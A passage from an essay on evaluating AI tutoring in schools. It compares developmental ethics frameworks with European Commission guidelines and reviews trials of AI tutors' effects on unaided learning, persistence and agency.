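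Trust covers the vulnerability of learners and the power that others have over them, which fits a developmental view quite well. But the definition combines people's confidence in an AI tool with whether the tool deserves it. A class might, for example, trust a chatbot because it is friendly, even though it teaches them incorrect chemistry.

Academic integrity includes crediting other people's work and not misrepresenting one's own contribution. These are duties for pupils, whereas most AI ethics concerns what others owe them. Academic integrity also requires schools to design assessments that remain valid when pupils can use generative AI.

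### Does the theory change anything?

A head teacher could reasonably ask why she needs a theory of human development if it leads to fairness, transparency and human oversight, principles the European guidelines already list.

The European Commission's 2022 guidelines give this objection some support. They set out the four considerations, but then base their 36 guiding questions on the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The six questions under human agency are mostly about teachers, such as whether a teacher stays in the loop and can notice anomalies, and none of the 36 is about whether pupils are becoming better able to direct their own lives. So the developmental definition of agency had little visible effect on what schools were to check.

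In 2026 the European Commission dropped the developmental definition of agency, but its questions became more developmental. It now asks whether teachers help students reflect on why the AI made a particular suggestion, and how a tool could help students develop skills for contributing to society. It still organises the questions by the same requirements, with diversity and fairness under separate headings. Evidently a committee can write good developmental questions without a developmental definition of agency. This counts against the view that good questions depend mainly on the theory, though it isn't a strong test, because the Commission never derived its questions from the considerations in either edition.

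The usual reply is that a theory changes what the principles mean and which of them matters most. Two parents may both ban phones at dinner, one because she wants the family to talk and the other because she worries about screen time, but they disagree when a grandmother rings on video. Similarly, somebody who values explanations because they help people act will not be satisfied with documentation that nobody can use. That reason also helps with Mutlu Cukurova's choice between an accurate system and one that teachers can follow. An explanation may be worth some loss of accuracy if it would help a teacher understand her pupil, but probably not if the system only predicts how many lunches to order.

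Much of this is common sense, and a good teacher might work it out without reading Vygotsky or Sen. The perseverance score is a better case for the theory. Like the software that teaches a child fractions alone, it could meet most of the seven requirements, but someone who cares about what children may become would still have a serious reason to reject it. A defender of the requirements could object to the score under societal wellbeing, but the company selling it could cite the same requirement, arguing that early help makes children happier.

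A developmental theory probably adds little when a school is checking whether an app leaks data, and more when an app passes every check and the school still has to decide whether to use it. But if the theory is wrong about how children develop, schools that rely on it will get bad advice in the cases that the checklist leaves to their judgement.

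## The framework applied to a tutoring system

One of the school cases in the European Commission's 2022 guidelines concerns a primary school with an intelligent tutoring system. The system matches problems to each child's predicted level and comments on her answers as she works, while her teacher follows her progress on a dashboard. The Commission highlights three guiding questions for this school:

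- Transparency: does the system focus on the learning outcomes the school expects, and how reliable are its predictions?
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: does it suit children with disabilities or special educational needs, and does it treat learners respectfully and adapt to their needs?
- Human agency and oversight: does the school monitor the system's use to prevent overconfidence in it or overreliance on it?

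Suppose the school can answer all three questions well. The predictions are usually right, the software reads problems aloud to a boy with dyslexia, and a weekly alert names the pupils who ask for the most hints. Tuomi's three domains would still raise more questions. Those below are illustrations, not Tuomi's own.

To assess agency, the school would ask what pupils can do without the tutor and which decisions they make while using it. If the software always picks the next problem, a pupil could finish a year of mathematics without ever deciding whether she was ready for something harder.

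To apply social fairness, the school would consider the children whom the system underestimates. For example, a boy might take the first test with a bad cold and score well below his ability. The tutor would then give him easy problems, which reveal little about whether he could solve hard ones, so its estimate of his ability would rise slowly. The school would also ask whether every child reaches the level that secondary school requires.

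Justified choice concerns the purchase. The school would ask what the tutor is for, whether the evidence comes from children of this age, and what result would make the school stop using it. It would share the answers with teachers and parents before anyone signed a contract. The Commission's full list includes a question about involving students or parents in the decision, but that question isn't among the three for this case.

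The two approaches often agree. A tutor with unreliable predictions fails both, and so does one that a child with dyslexia can't use. Both also cover overreliance, but the Commission asks whether monitoring exists, and a school's monitoring can miss the problem. The weekly alert would catch a pupil who asks for hints all day, but not one who never asks because the tutor never gives her anything difficult. So a tutor could pass the Commission's test while scores rise all year, and still fail on agency because pupils can't start a problem unless someone has chosen it for them.

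Conversely, a tutoring system that makes mediocre predictions might be good for agency if it let pupils see and dispute its predictions.

### Scores with and without AI

Researchers have tested how well scores with AI predict ability without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the best-known experiment. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

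An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers varied only what pupils could use during practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold full solutions. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

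| Compared with classes without AI | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

These are relative changes. Pupils without AI averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam, so the 17% drop was about five marks.

GPT Tutor is the more relevant result for the primary school, because its designers had tried to protect learning. Practice scores more than doubled, but exam scores didn't change. A dashboard that showed only practice scores would have made the tool look very successful. It would also have made the class look more equal, since both tools narrowed the spread of practice grades, but Bastani and colleagues found no such narrowing in the exam. Asking the pupils wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam, and those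 with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate one would probably not remove the harm. When the researchers asked GPT Base for answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If faulty reasoning had misled the pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones GPT-4 got wrong through bad logic, and the researchers found no evidence of this. Pupils mostly asked GPT Base for the answer, and a model that is always right would make copying more tempting.

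The 17% drop is less certain than it looks because the researchers assigned whole classes to each tool. Pupils in one class share a teacher and other influences, so fifty classes provide less evidence than a thousand separate pupils would. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reports that the drop is sensitive to how one corrects for this grouping. The contrast between GPT Tutor's large practice gains and its flat exam results doesn't depend on that drop.

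Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system much closer to the one in the primary school. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All pupils had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half the pupils worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

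The algorithm starts with a guess about the pupil, based on a pre-course survey and any results from earlier modules. It updates the guess using the number of serious attempts she needs and the quality of her conversations with the chatbot. Then it simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that should help her most, and gives her the first problem in it.

Pupils with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Chung and colleagues say that some estimates equate this with six to nine months of schooling, which is hard to take literally because the whole course lasted five months. They analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding dropouts and some others, but found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. The trial is good evidence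 that choosing problems well helps, but it can't show whether the chatbot helped, because everyone had it.

The algorithm's estimate of each pupil includes a "mastery ceiling", the performance she would reach if she solved every problem. This ceiling matters for social fairness. It is probably harmless in a short programming course, but over six years of primary school it would amount to a prediction of a child's limits. If it kept her away from hard problems, nobody would find out that it was wrong.

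The most encouraging evidence comes from universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI tools that lecturers designed for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, although the plausible range runs from almost nothing to more than half a standard deviation. The tools ranged from practice tutors to simulated business meetings, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

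Other recent results also suggest that how people use AI matters a great deal. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI, and tested them without AI immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had used AI learned more, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. The advantage lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. But if students chose how to use it, the more motivated ones may have chosen tutoring, which could explain why their advantage lasted.

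### What short trials can't show

Studies rarely follow pupils for much longer than a week, which is a short time in a child's development. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an exception, in which a personalised AI dialogue corrected misconceptions about psychology and still had an advantage over a neutral conversation two months later. In the Turkish experiment, pupils sat the exam in the same session as the practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in UK classrooms, recommends following pupils for several months and using external tests to find out whether early successes last.

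Longer studies would also have to look beyond exam results, for example at whether a girl chooses mathematics at sixteen. Children change a great deal without any software, so a school that compares a pupil with her younger self will attribute to the tutor some changes that came from growing up. The school needs a comparison group of similar children who didn't use the tutor, and such a group is hard to keep together over several years.

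Persistence is one trait that researchers have measured directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI help performed worse once it was gone and were more likely to give up. This is worrying for a school that cares about agency, but participants may have given up simply because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool, and a brief experiment can't distinguish that from a lasting habit.

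All of this is harder to apply to young children, because the trials in Turkey and Taipei tested teenagers and the larger trial tested university students. Most of these students could read, calculate and plan their work before they used an AI tutor. An adult who relies too heavily on AI may lose a skill and later recover it, but an eight-year-old may not have learned it in the first place.

### Three objections

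A search for the title of Tuomi's paper returns its catalogue records but no published criticism, although a citation index might list some. The objections below are therefore ones a critic could make, and the tutoring case tests them well.

Tuomi's abstract names three domains but gives no way to score a system on any of them and no threshold for it to meet. A company could advertise that its tutor builds agency, and a head teacher would have no agreed way to test the claim. The Commission's questions have a milder version of this problem. The Commission asks whether security is "sufficient" without saying how much is enough, but security engineers at least have standard tests.

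A school can measure for itself how well pupils work without the tutor. Once every half-term, it could switch off the tutor for a lesson, hand out unfamiliar problems, and count how many pupils start without prompting, find a workable method and catch their own mistakes. It could run the same test in a similar class that hasn't yet started using the tutor, and stop using the tutor if the class that had it did clearly worse. With thirty pupils in each class, chance variation would often hide a real difference, so several schools would have to pool their results.

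This would cover only part of agency. If the school recorded results for each child, it would have something very like the perseverance scores that made Tuomi call for a moratorium, so it should keep results only for the class as a whole and use them to judge the software. On balance, the objection is right about the framework as a purchasing standard, but schools and researchers could supply the missing measure.

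Someone must decide what counts as good development. Some parents want a school to teach obedience, modesty or loyalty to a tradition before it teaches independent choice. If the school chooses a tutoring system that encourages children to question its suggestions, it imposes a view of the good life on families who may not share it.

Every school chooses educational aims for children to some extent, and so does anyone who designs a tutoring system, though parents may never hear about the designer's choice. Tuomi argues that a society must negotiate the aims of education politically, which at least lets parents see the decision and dispute it. Agency also has an advantage over many other aims, because a child who learns to choose can still choose her parents' tradition.

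Neither point fully answers the objection. Parents who value obedience may say, correctly, that teaching a child to choose isn't neutral. Negotiation also produces losers, and Tuomi thinks the democratic process that used to set the curriculum has broken down, so his remedy relies on an institution he considers damaged. Requiring only a few common aims would limit the conflict. The Commission asks whether learners can opt out if nobody has adequately addressed their concerns, which is a useful question here, provided that a child who opts out still gets good teaching.

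**Long-term effects become known too late.** *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for a graduate admissions test, acknowledges that AI improves so quickly that AI tutors can be out of date before anyone publishes results on retention.

Some evidence about a product remains useful after the product changes, however. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, and the differences between them came from their instructions and the teachers' material. If pupils learn little when software gives them answers, that probably remains true when a company replaces the model. A school can therefore ask about the design today, including whether pupils must attempt a problem first and whether hints become rarer as they improve.

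Quick trials can also help. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports one in which pupils revising for GCSE science, an exam that English pupils take at about sixteen, used either an AI tutor or their usual methods. Those with the tutor scored 2.56 marks higher on average, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more dropped out in the group without the tutor, which may have distorted the result.

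The European Commission recommends introducing AI gradually, since its consequences are very difficult to predict. The primary school could sign a one-year contract and start with half the classes, adding the others if the results were good. Tuomi told the "la Caixa" Foundation that "haste is never a good advisor" and that teachers need protection from pressure. But a study that ends when a child is fourteen would come too late to help her if she struggles with fractions this year. The objection is a good reason to make decisions easy to reverse, but it doesn't justify ignoring development.

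### Three later proposals

Some later writers deal with these objections better than Tuomi's three headings do, though each has a different strength. The most practical is Nomisha Kurian (2025), who presents her framework in *Introducing "Developmentally Aligned Design"*. It has four parts:

- Perceptual fit: sounds, images and pace suit a child's senses, and a reading app understands a toddler who says "wabbit".
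- Cognitive scaffolding: tasks are slightly too hard for the child alone, and hints fade as she improves.
- Interface simplicity: menus are shallow and screens offer few options.
- Relational integrity: the software says it is a computer, never claims to be sad when a child leaves, and limits the length of sessions.

A school could check most of this in an afternoon before buying anything, so Kurian largely answers the objections about measures and timing. Her framework is also closer to Vygotsky than its emphasis on present abilities suggests, because cognitive scaffolding uses his zone of proximal development. But research on child development can't determine what children should become. A tutor could have simple menus, gradually withdraw its hints and always be polite while training children for a narrow test. Kurian wants educators and child-rights advocates to join the earliest design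 discussions, which would help, but she gives no procedure for resolving their disagreements.

*Situated AI ethics*, by Juliana Raffaghelli and her colleagues, is more useful on paternalism. It combines activity theory with the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's account of development, in which family, school, institutions and culture all shape a child and one another. It examines decisions about AI at five levels, from the individual to the global, and treats refusing AI as a real option. On this account, a teacher at the primary school who finds the tutor unsuitable might face a contract that somebody else signed and a government that wants schools to innovate. Her ethical judgement would matter little unless she had the power to act on it.

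They reject the demand for a measure, arguing that checklists can lead to "ethical washing", a superficial treatment of moral problems. The warning is fair, but without some agreed test it is hard to tell a good negotiation from one that the most confident person won. Their approach does suit technology that keeps changing, because they expect every settlement to produce new tensions and need adjustment.

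Viberg and colleagues report on a June 2025 workshop in Germany for researchers from several disciplines. They describe four ways to protect agency: people oversee AI, AI complements human abilities, users learn to judge its output, and people design the surrounding relationships and institutions together. The participants saw value in benchmarks for AI's effect on agency, and Viberg and colleagues call for longer studies. The benchmarks and studies would address the objections about measurement and timing, but they are still only plans. The participants also discussed paternalism and asked whose values should prevail, but they didn't settle the question.

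Their report also suggests restricting what AI does at first and expanding its role as learners gain skill and confidence. This is compatible with Kurian's fading hints, although it sounds like the reverse. A tutor could give a nine-year-old less and less help with fractions as she masters them, and her school could then let her use AI more freely on a project where fractions are only one step.
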